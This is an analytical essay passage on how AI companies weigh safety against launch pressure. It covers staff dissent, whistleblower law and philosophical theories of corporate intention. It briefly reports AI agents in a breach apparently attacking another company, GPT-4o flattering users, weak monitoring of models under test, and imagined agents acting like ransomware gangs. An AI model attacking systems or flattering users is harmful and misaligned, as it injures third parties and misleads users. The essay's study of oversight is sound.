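Analysts can come under similar pressure. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, complained in a farewell message of a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as "an informal promotional entity" for the company. He studied economics, not model safety, so his complaint suggests only that research teams can feel pressure to produce favourable findings.

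Competition changes what a company's leaders want. A company with no rivals could spend an extra month on testing and lose only a month's sales, while one with several rivals might lose the customers for good. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 partly because of competition. The earlier version committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

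That argument may be correct, but it also means Anthropic may accept risks it would reject if it could choose for the whole industry. The policy is also unusually frank about the conflict inside the company. It says that work on safety improvements can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and may require sacrifices from several parts of the company. Anthropic therefore publishes a list of goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and reports whether it has met them. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, this makes the neglected task easier to measure. But the goals are not binding commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress.

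There is evidence that testing clashed directly with the release schedule at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, described a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. The letter cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

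If the report is accurate, the executives faced the same choice between two tasks as the engineer in the example, and chose the one with a deadline. The report would also weaken any claim that nobody senior knew about the gap in monitoring. It would not show that the executives expected a break-in, since a general warning about monitoring is much less specific than a warning that agents will attack another company.

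### When staff are more cautious than the company

In the example, an engineer who thought an hour of testing was worth $80 for its own sake would no longer prefer the launch. If the engineer valued it at more than $80, they would test all week, even though they would find nothing in the last 30 hours and the launch would never happen. The company would then have too much testing instead of too little.

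Many people on safety teams joined because they thought AI could be very dangerous, and their job is to look for signs that it is. They see failed tests that customers never hear about, and colleagues are more likely to blame them for a missed flaw than for a lost sale. They may therefore understand the danger better than executives, but they may also overestimate it because they study it all day, or give too little weight to a product's benefits because selling it is someone else's job.

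The largest public expression of concern was *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition published in July 2026. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that AI's abilities could then exceed people's capacity to understand or control it. It described each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The 1,171 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow development across the whole frontier. They did not demand a pause, and the petition was not really a revolt against management.

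Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the petition. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed AI development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to government-led work, while Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Google had not yet responded, and Meta declined to comment. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had published his opposition the same day, arguing that preaching doom and centralising regulation was the greater danger. But Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition.

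At Meta, a senior researcher and the chief executive openly disagreed. At OpenAI and Anthropic, researchers and executives agreed that a coordinated slowdown might be necessary, but this did not settle what the companies should do without one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for a slowdown voluntarily, before the government got involved. Critics quoted by Huxiu suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules in their own favour. That is a fair worry about a company that asks for regulation, but it explains less well why a junior researcher would sign.

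Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shared much of Coxon's fear but stayed at the company. He personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

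David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, objected to how the company worked from day to day. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought fixing problems as they appeared would stop working once AI agents could act autonomously. He asked readers to imagine agents that behaved like ransomware gangs, never slept and locked hospitals out of their own systems.

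David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also called for a new science of controlling autonomous agents and argued that new rules and laws would not be enough.

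OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and stopped training its most advanced models, which gave that reply some support. But Robinson could accept this and still object to a company that moves at full speed until something goes wrong. He wrote safety reports for years, so he is well placed to describe how much time was available for them, but he has less direct knowledge of what executives said when they set the dates.

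By November, the worry had spread to models the companies had not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees reportedly no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should keep such models for internal use, and others thought they should stop training new ones. Researchers and employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

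OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Within a week, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing releases.

Mills did not name the sources or give a number for "many". Their fear about profits was also a prediction about what executives would do, and Anthropic's pause is evidence against that prediction, at least for now. The reports are better evidence that there is a large disagreement than that the employees are right about how it will end.

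### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of what dissatisfied people can do. They can leave (exit), or complain and try to change things (voice). Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. But voice is usually stronger when the people in charge know that the speaker could leave.

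Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman wondered why Nigeria's railways stayed so bad despite competition from lorries. He concluded that competition had made matters worse, because the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries and stopped complaining. The railways could rely on public money, so losing customers did not force them to improve.

If the employees most worried about safety resign first, those who remain are less worried on average, even though nothing about the models has changed. Rivals often gain from these departures. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. OpenAI lost a leading researcher, but it also no longer had a persistent critic in its meetings.

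Employees can have a lot of power when they threaten to quit together, as they did in the letter that helped to restore Altman in November 2023. A safety team of a few dozen would have much less bargaining power, unless engineers and product staff threatened to quit too.

### Where an employee can take a concern

An employee who wants to stay can start with the company's own reporting channels. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to investigate, keep a record and update the board quarterly. It must tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. It also shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so they can check what it tells the public.

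Anthropic also commits not to impose agreements that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. That rules out the kind of contract OpenAI used before May 2024. But the internal reporting channel only covers breaches of the policy. A researcher who thinks the policy itself allows something reckless has no breach to report, and has to persuade the people who wrote the policy to change it.

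California's SB 53 provides another route by protecting employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

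If a dismissed employee proves that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This standard helps employees in court, but the law leaves large gaps. It does not protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside research organisation, and an engineer with no safety duties may not qualify for protection. It is also unclear whether a badly rushed test amounts to a specific danger before anything has gone wrong.

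Employees who find these channels too narrow can speak publicly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to the public if no adequate channel existed. Six signatories, all current or former OpenAI employees, remained anonymous.

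A letter protects its signatories better when a thousand people sign it, because a company cannot easily dismiss them all. But to attract that many, it usually has to ask for something most people can accept. *Pacing the Frontier* does not name a model that should be delayed or accuse any executive of anything. A report about one rushed test would be much more useful to a board, but also much easier to trace to its author.

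### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their dismissal became the test case for these protections. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular, and 394 OpenAI employees had endorsed pacing by signing the petition.

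OpenAI gave its fullest public explanation on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not specify what each person had done. The letter from House Democrats adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

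Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute the company's account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, they maintain that they followed the company's norms as they stood at the time. They write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still making up its internal policies for it. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation, so his job was to talk closely to METR, but he said OpenAI had objected to the way he did it.

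Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. He says he coordinated with directors and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's research to The Information, a technology news site.

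ABC News also reported Balesni's view that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The public evidence does not settle whether this is true. A company has good reasons to control who learns about its unreleased models, particularly after a serious security failure. Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI cannot show what the researchers disclosed, and the researchers cannot show that it was harmless.

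The two explanations can both be partly true. Managers may enforce a rule strictly against someone they find troublesome and overlook the same conduct in a colleague they like. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who broke similar rules, especially those who worked on products. The August versions of the policies would also help, as would any messages in which managers discussed the researchers' public statements before the investigation began. The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted an answer by 13 November.

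SB 53 might not help the three much, even if their account is correct. They say they were doing their jobs, which included talking to outsiders, and do not claim to have reported a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The statute also does not list METR or a researcher at another organisation among the people an employee may tell.

Korbak and colleagues were particularly worried about the effect on the remaining employees. If behaviour that seemed normal in September could end a career in October, a cautious employee would stop talking to outside experts long before reaching any real limit. This could happen even if every dismissal was justified, because colleagues cannot see the evidence. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but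 it included METR in the embedded assessments it announced in November.

### Leaving or staying

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) called on safety-minded employees to quit. In their letter, published the same day, the researchers urged their former colleagues at OpenAI to stay and keep holding the company to its mission, describing them as a "frontline defense".

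There is a good case for Bengio's advice. A company's respected safety researchers reassure customers, regulators and recruits, even when its executives ignore their recommendations. Their technical work can also speed up the race, since a company can sell a model sooner if researchers have made its behaviour reliable. Someone who leaves can explain the dangers to the public and work for a regulator or an independent testing organisation, where they won't have to meet launch dates.

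The case for worried employees to stay is that their replacements might be less worried. A less worried employee might have written easier alignment tests for GPT-6.1 Astra or explained away its bad results. Outside testers also depend on employees who understand the system to tell them where to look.

Hirschman observed that people who leave an organisation that endangers the public are still exposed to the danger, unlike customers who stop buying a bad product. The same applies to a researcher who resigns from OpenAI, who will still live with whatever it releases. This gives people a respectable reason to stay, and the reason grows stronger as the organisation gets worse. Hirschman thought that officials in this position could persuade themselves to stay long after they had lost all influence, while the organisation pointed to their presence as proof that it tolerated dissent.

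Whether to stay or leave probably depends on the job. An alignment tester whose findings can delay a launch loses influence by leaving. Someone whose warnings go unanswered, or who mainly documents decisions other people have already made, loses much less and may be more useful outside. A researcher who stays to prevent the worst would benefit from writing down beforehand what would count as failure, such as a second launch over the safety team's objections. Without such a limit, the researcher can easily treat that launch as another reason to stay.

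## The view that only people have intentions

Mikita Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Philosophers who think that only people have intentions, often called individualists, would ask whose reason that was. On their view, if an executive ordered the dismissals to silence the three, the accusation is true of that executive. But if every manager involved cared only about how sensitive information was handled, the accusation is false, and no further fact about OpenAI could make it true.

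### A mind and the body it moves

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez gave this view its best-known defence in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983). Setting aside negligence and omissions, he argued that an act belongs to whoever formed the intention to do it and carried it out by moving a body under their direct control. On his account, a company's employees can do both, but the company itself has no mind to form an intention and no body to move.

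In a large company, one person often forms a plan and another carries it out, as when a chief executive approves a release and an engineer types the command. Velasquez allowed that people can form a plan with help, and the chief executive also physically acts, even if only by signing a form. So the release consists of several people's acts, and each person is responsible for their own part. Velasquez denied that the company is an additional author with an intention separate from theirs.

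He also argued that to hold someone morally responsible for a wrong is to say that they are liable to blame and punishment, and that nobody can punish a company without hurting its members, some of whom may be innocent. A fine on OpenAI could reduce the value of shares held by employees who had opposed the release. This argument is weaker, because punishing a guilty person often hurts innocent people too, such as a prisoner's children. It also concerns what to do about a company's wrongs, and a company could have intentions even if punishing it were unfair.

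Some philosophers argue that a company must be a separate agent because some things are true of it but of none of its members. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez traced this core argument to the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part. A crowd can surround a building although nobody in it could do so alone, but the crowd is still only those people.

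Velasquez could also explain why people talk so readily about what companies want. People say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, which helps predict when the heating will come on. He thought companies have only this "as if" kind of intention. Someone who says a company intends something may be describing how it behaves or recommending that others treat it as though it had a purpose.

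Rönnegard (2015), in *コーポレート・モラル・エージェンシー論の誤りを証明する*, the Japanese translation of a 2013 article, proposed a simpler argument. He wrote that a moral agent must be able to choose its own intentions, which requires being aware of what it is choosing. He drew on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their desires. Someone who wants to eat meat can think about the animal and decide not to act on that desire. A donkey can pick sugar over hay, but it cannot reflect on whether to want sugar.

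A company is not aware of anything, so it fails this test. Peter French, and later Christian List and Philip Pettit, argued that a company's decision procedures can give it intentions of its own. Rönnegard compared such a procedure to a computer program. The members choose the procedure, and they still have to decide whether to act on its answer.

Rönnegard's argument is more convincing about blame than about intention. A donkey walking towards the sugar arguably intends to reach it, though nobody would hold the donkey morally responsible. Someone could therefore agree with him that companies are not moral agents and still think they have intentions of a simpler kind.

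### What "the company decided" means

If individualists are right, ordinary sentences about companies need to be translated into sentences about people. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig worked out in detail how to do this. One of his examples is "The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation is constitutional". According to Michael Bratman's review of Ludwig's 2017 book, *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, this means that there was an event, a ruling to this effect, whose only agents were the members of the Court in 1896. The translation mentions the Court only to identify those people, and rules that enough people accept determine who the members are.

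One member, John Marshall Harlan, dissented. In Ludwig's translation, he was still an agent of the ruling, although he wanted the opposite result. Likewise, "the executives decided to release the chatbot" could be true even if one of them voted against it. A critic can learn from the sentence who took part, but needs other evidence of what each executive wanted.

Often one person acts for a whole group. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) gives the example that when lawyers file bankruptcy papers, people say the corporation has filed for bankruptcy. The lawyers are proxies, which means that under the right conditions their acts count as someone else's. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig identifies a corporation with its shareholders. If managers and employees who aren't shareholders run it, they are the shareholders' proxies.

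Ludwig's analysis treats a company's shareholders as its members, so a sentence about the company's actions is not directly about a manager who owns no shares. Bratman found this odd. For a listed company, the sentence "the company paused its releases" would be partly about people who had bought a few shares and learned of the pause from the news. An individualist could avoid this problem by counting the people who hold the relevant posts as the members, whether or not they own shares.

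Ludwig concluded that institutions are not agents. He argued that an intention makes sense only as part of a large web of beliefs and desires, and that a committee's supposed mind "can really be quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". Bratman was not convinced, because a theory of what happens inside a person who acts does not show that nobody acted. A theory of what happens among an institution's members might likewise explain how the institution acts. A critic who agreed with Bratman could mean "the company intended it" literally, but would still have to prove what the people in the company thought and did.

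### From counting heads to shared plans

The simplest account is that a company intends whatever all or most of its members intend. Philosophers call this the summative account. Anthony Quinton, who defended it in the 1970s, thought that saying the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are determined to resist it.

This may be true of a social class, but not of a company. Suppose the chatbot company has 2,000 employees and keeps its launch date, 14 May, secret from all but 30 of them. The company intends to launch on 14 May, even though 98.5% of its employees don't know about the plan. The account also implies intentions that don't exist. All 2,000 employees could intend to sell their own shares after a stock market listing without the company intending to sell anything.

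An individualist could count only the people with authority over the launch, but would then have to establish who really had that authority. Even among those people, matching intentions are not enough, because people can want the same thing without having a plan in common. Two executives, for example, might each privately intend to release the flawed chatbot while expecting the other to object.

Bratman's theory, which he set out most fully in *Shared Agency* (2014), is that people share an intention when their individual plans interlock. These two executives lack such an intention. The table gives his main conditions in simplified form.

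| Bratman's condition | A chief executive and a product head who share a plan |
|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it together | Each intends that they release the chatbot on 14 May |
| Each intends it to happen partly through the other's intention | Neither plans to get the release by forging the other's approval |
| Each intends that their detailed plans fit together | One wants to launch worldwide and the other only in Europe, but both mean to settle the difference |
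| Each believes that they will succeed if both keep to the plan | Both think the launch is achievable |
| Each keeps the intention only while the other does, and both believe this | Either would drop the plan if the other withdrew |
| All of this is out in the open between them | Each knows what the other intends, and knows that the other knows |

The second condition rules out the case where one person intends that "we" go to New York but plans to take the other there in the boot of a car. To act together, the two must also respond to each other as they carry out the plan.

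In the original example, the product head saw only a line about "minor issues" and the chief executive approved a date. They share an intention to release the chatbot, but not to release it with a dangerous flaw, since neither knows about the danger. The two testers know about it but have no part in the plan. If both executives had read the reports and agreed by email to postpone the repair until after the launch, they would share an intention to release the chatbot unrepaired, but still not an intention to hurt anyone.

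Bratman designed the theory for small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, so it needs some additions to fit a company, where many employees do their part only because they are paid. In his review of Ludwig, Bratman discussed a similar case from the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, in which a judge does the job only for the salary. He suggested that such a judge can still be a member of the institution if the salary or authority the judge responds to comes from other people's shared plans. At the chatbot company, a few executives could share the plan to launch, and the engineers could carry it out for their wages.

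The philosopher Margaret Gilbert denies that a shared intention reduces to personal intentions, even interlocking ones. On her theory, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something as a body. They become committed once each has openly shown that they are ready to commit together with the others. After that, nobody can withdraw without the others' agreement, and if someone fails to do their part, the others have a right to complain.

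Gilbert describes two hikers who agree to climb to the top of a hill. On the way up, each decides to go only part of the way but doesn't tell the other. She thinks they still share the intention to reach the top, though neither personally intends to.

Suppose the executives agree at a meeting to release the chatbot on 14 May. On the way home, each decides that the flaw is too serious, but nobody speaks up, and the engineers launch on schedule. The shared intention ended that evening on Bratman's account, but on Gilbert's it lasted until the launch because the executives never released one another from it. They could also have jointly accepted at the meeting that the flaw was minor, even if none of them believed it.

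Gilbert's account plausibly describes some meetings, but it only partly supports Velasquez's view because it allows a group to have an intention that none of its members has. She agrees with him only that such an intention depends on what people do, since the executives had to agree openly before they could be committed to anything.

### Hiding behind the company

The individualist view also has a practical attraction, because it separates employees who take part in wrongdoing from those who object. National Semiconductor, an American chip maker, pleaded guilty in 1984 in a case over faked tests on chips for the US military. It accepted responsibility as a company but refused to name the employees involved. Velasquez drew on the case in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*. Newspaper reports at the time described two workers who had tried to stop the cheating. Saying that "the company"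 was responsible protects the people who faked the tests and is unfair to the two who objected.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Corporations Are Not People Too*, Rönnegard similarly objected that the authorities fined banks for misleading investors instead of charging the people who had done it. Goldman Sachs paid $550 million, about 4% of a year's profits. Rönnegard thought punishing individuals would deter wrongdoing better because people, unlike companies, are aware of being punished.

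The Goldman case does not fit his complaint perfectly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also sued one of the bank's traders, Fabrice Tourre, over the same deal, and a jury found him liable for fraud in 2013. The commission sued none of the bank's top executives over it. A search for guilty individuals can easily end with a fairly junior employee who wrote incriminating emails.

Part of Rönnegard's own theory makes this more likely. He argued that if one person hires another to steal a competitor's secrets, both are responsible for the theft. But if shareholders ask a manager to make profits and the manager decides to steal secrets, only the manager is responsible. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who demands a launch by Friday and leaves the details to staff is not responsible for a tester's decision to bury a report. At most, the chief executive was careless in not preventing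 it. Executives who can no longer blame the company might therefore blame their employees, especially if they are careful not to ask how the work gets done.

Individualists therefore need detailed evidence about what senior people knew, as do courts that convict a company only if they can find a guilty senior person in it. An individualist who read OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach would want to know who approved the restart of hacking evaluations on 7 July and what that person had read, which the company's use of "we" does not show.

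### Harms that nobody intended

The main difficulty for individualists is harm that nobody in the company intended or foresaw. The sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted it. If nobody did, individualists must conclude that OpenAI did not intend it either.

Sometimes it is hard to identify even one careless person. Suppose 50 employees each skip a small check before a launch, and each omission has a 0.2% chance of letting a serious flaw through. Few people would call any one of them grossly negligent for taking a risk of 1 in 500. But if the omissions are independent, the chance that at least one serious flaw gets through is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%. A manager who knowingly accepted a 9.5% risk of serious harm might well be reckless, but here nobody knowingly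 accepted that risk.

Individualists reply that somebody designed the launch process, and somebody should have added up the risks. Rönnegard held that the people who create a company's structure are morally responsible for its bad results if they intended them or breached a duty of care, while the structure itself is only a cause. In the GPT-4o case, somebody decided to launch although expert testers thought the model felt wrong, and somebody left sycophancy out of the launch tests although a test for it already existed. An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could probably name these people and judge whether they were careless.

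Rönnegard thought that a harm nobody intended and nobody had a duty to prevent was morally no different from the harm done by a falling tree. Individualists can reduce the number of such cases by pointing out that many companies give someone the job of looking at the whole risk. When a company has no such person, individualists can blame the directors for not appointing one.

Even when this reply succeeds, it usually shows only that someone was careless. If the executive who designed the chatbot company's launch bonuses never thought about the testers, an individualist can accuse the executive of negligence but not of intending to ignore them. That charge may seem too mild if the reports have gone unread for years.

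But the executive is unlikely to stay ignorant that long. The first injury might be nobody's fault, if the people who designed the launch process had taken reasonable care. After that, somebody has to decide whether to change the process. By the fifth injury, an individualist would look for the people who knew about the other four and could have changed it.

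## The view that a company has intentions of its own

Suppose an investigator looks for the people who could have prevented the chatbot company's fifth injury and finds nobody who deserves much blame. The staff who dealt with the earlier cases have left. Their successors earn bonuses for launching on time, and each committee follows rules it inherited. An individualist would have to stop there or go back to whoever wrote the rules. Some philosophers think the company itself may have intended to launch regardless of what its testers found.

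People who hold this view think that a group can organise its work in a way that gives the organisation aims, which need not match the aims of anyone in it. They do not believe that the organisation has an immaterial mind separate from its members.

### French's chart and rules

Peter French made the best-known early case for this view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that every company has an internal decision structure, which includes a chart of roles setting out who reports to whom and who may decide what. The structure also includes rules for recognising when a decision is the company's rather than an individual's. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as whether the right committee voted. Others concern policy, meaning the company's settled goals and beliefs about its business.

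French imagined three executives at Gulf Oil deciding whether the company should join a uranium cartel. Junior colleagues have prepared many reports, and so many people have worked on them that no single author's private motives matter much by the time the reports reach the executives. The three executives vote to join. Under Gulf's procedures, their vote is also Gulf's decision, much as a player's kick can also be a team's goal. French concluded that if joining also fits Gulf's policy, Gulf joined intentionally and for its own reasons. Even if an executive voted yes in return for a bribe, Gulf's reason for joining would still be its policy.

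The argument relies on the idea that one event can be intentional under one description and not under another. Hamlet means to kill the man behind the curtain, who is Polonius, but he doesn't mean to kill Polonius. French thought the cartel vote could likewise be intentional as an act of Gulf's even if none of the executives had Gulf's reasons for it.

Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the kind of structure French described. In its chart of roles, the Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Its rule of recognition is that a release becomes OpenAI's decision when that person approves it. OpenAI wrote that "we" could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. An individualist would ask which people thought so, while French would ask whether people in the right roles had reached that conclusion in the right way.

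Rules like these also explain how two groups with the same members can have different views. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of a company whose dress code committee and phone committee happen to have the same members. They all think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know this about each other, but only the dress code committee has a view on spandex. OpenAI has a similar structure, because most directors of its nonprofit also sit on the corporation's board. If those directors agreed that a model was too dangerous, nobody could tell from their opinions alone whether the nonprofit, the corporation or neither had decided anything.

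Velasquez objected that such rules only lead people to treat a vote as the company's intention, without giving the company a real one. Another, more practical weakness of French's account is that if a company's intentions depend on its official policy, it could publish an excellent safety policy and dismiss every breach as an employee's unauthorised act.

A defender can reply that a company's real policy is whatever its people reliably act on and get rewarded for, an idea close to one that the legal scholar Elise Bant has developed for courts. The chatbot company may have a printed rule that managers must read every test report, but its bonuses and habits amount to a different rule. This is a good reply, but it loses some of the theory's simplicity, because an investigator can no longer infer the company's intentions from its organization chart and rulebook and has to find out who holds real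 authority and how they use it.

### Three reviewers vote on a release

Most of the three executives voted for Gulf's decision. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, argued, however, that a group sometimes has to depart from what most of its members vote for. They started from a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed in courts with several judges. The puzzle also applies to a safety committee.

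Suppose a company will release a model only if the model crosses no danger threshold and its safeguards are sufficient. Three reviewers assess both conditions, and each supports release if they think both are met and opposes it otherwise.

| | Does it stay below every danger threshold? | Are the safeguards sufficient? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
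| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

No reviewer has made a mistake in logic, but a majority accepts each condition for a release and a majority rejects the release. The company holds the model back if it counts the votes in the last column, but releases it if it counts the votes on each condition and then applies its rule. The reviewers' opinions are the same either way, so whoever chooses the procedure decides the outcome.

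Both procedures have a drawback. If the company releases the model, it goes against two of its three reviewers. If it holds the model back, it cannot give a regulator or product head a reason that most of its reviewers accept, because a majority denies that the model has crossed a threshold and a majority denies that the safeguards are too weak. The committee could also keep its "no" and change its official answer on one of the conditions, for example by declaring the safeguards insufficient, but it would then be overruling the majority on that condition.

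List and Pettit proved that no method of combining people's views can meet all six of the requirements below, so a better voting system would not help. The theorem covers any group of two or more people who must judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

| Requirement | What it means | What a group can do if it gives this up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works for every possible combination of consistent personal views | Discuss the matter until the members' views are similar enough |
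| Anonymity | Everyone's views carry the same weight | Let one person decide |
| Systematicity | The same pattern of votes produces the same result on every question | Vote only on the conditions and deduce the rest |
| Completeness | The group accepts either each claim or its opposite | Require a very large majority and leave some questions open |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a claim and its opposite | Live with contradictions |
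| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from its other views | Refuse to draw the conclusion |

The three reviewers show why the theorem holds. Two of them think the model stays below every threshold, two think the safeguards are sufficient, and two think these claims are not both true. A method that treats all people and all claims alike must therefore accept all three views or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. Accepting none is also contradictory, because the method must answer every question. If it rejects the view that the claims are not both true, it must accept that both are true, even though it has rejected each one.

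The proof extends to any larger odd number of reviewers. Adding reviewers in pairs, where one accepts both conditions and the other rejects both, keeps support for the three views equal. An even number of reviewers can split equally over whether both conditions hold. A method that treats the two answers alike must then accept both answers or neither.

List and Pettit thought few groups would tolerate the last two options in the table, because contradictory views are a poor guide to action. The other four are common. OpenAI gives up equal weight by letting one person make the final decision. Anthropic requires two people to approve a release, so when they disagree about a risk, the company may have no settled view of it.

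Requiring a large majority keeps the group's views consistent because it guarantees that at least one member agrees with everything the group accepts. With three questions, a claim would need support from more than two-thirds of the reviewers, or at least seven out of nine. At most two reviewers then reject each accepted claim, so at most six reject any of the three. At least three reviewers accept them all, and since their own views are consistent, the group's must be too. The drawback is that the group may be unable to answer the question it most needs to settle.

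### When a group overrules its members

List and Pettit inferred that a group, such as a company, that has to act and wants its views to be consistent must sometimes adopt a view that most, or even all, of its members reject. In one of their examples, three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so if the company decides by voting on the conditions, it must make the sacrifice even though no employee supports it.

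Few committees vote on all the conditions at once, but Pettit (2003) argued in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that the problem also builds up over time. Suppose the chatbot company's committee votes two to one in March that, before a launch, staff must repair any flaw that could injure a user. In April it votes two to one that the dosage flaw could injure a user. In May it must decide whether to launch with the flaw unrepaired. One member voted with the majority both times and wants to wait. The other two want to launch, one because she supports the rule but thinks the flaw is harmless, and the other because he thinks the flaw is dangerous but never liked the rule. To stay consistent with its earlier votes, the committee must delay the launch, even though most of its members want to go ahead.

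Pettit used the term "collectivizing reason" for members reasoning from what their group has already accepted, whether or not they agree with it. He concluded that a group that regularly does this has a mind of its own, but not consciousness.

The votes do not support so strong a conclusion. Anyone who knows how the three reviewers answered each question and which procedure the company uses can work out whether it will release the model, without assuming that the company has a mind of its own. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) defended the stronger claim that facts about a group agent do not readily reduce to facts about its members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) calls the central argument for this claim invalid. A group's view on a question may differ from most members' views on it, and may depend on what they think about other questions, but still be nothing more than the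 result of their views and their procedure.

This criticism seems right, but part of the argument still holds. Nobody can discover a company's view just by asking what most of its people think. If two of the three reviewers privately opposed the release, that would not prove that the company had decided against it or had released the model by accident.

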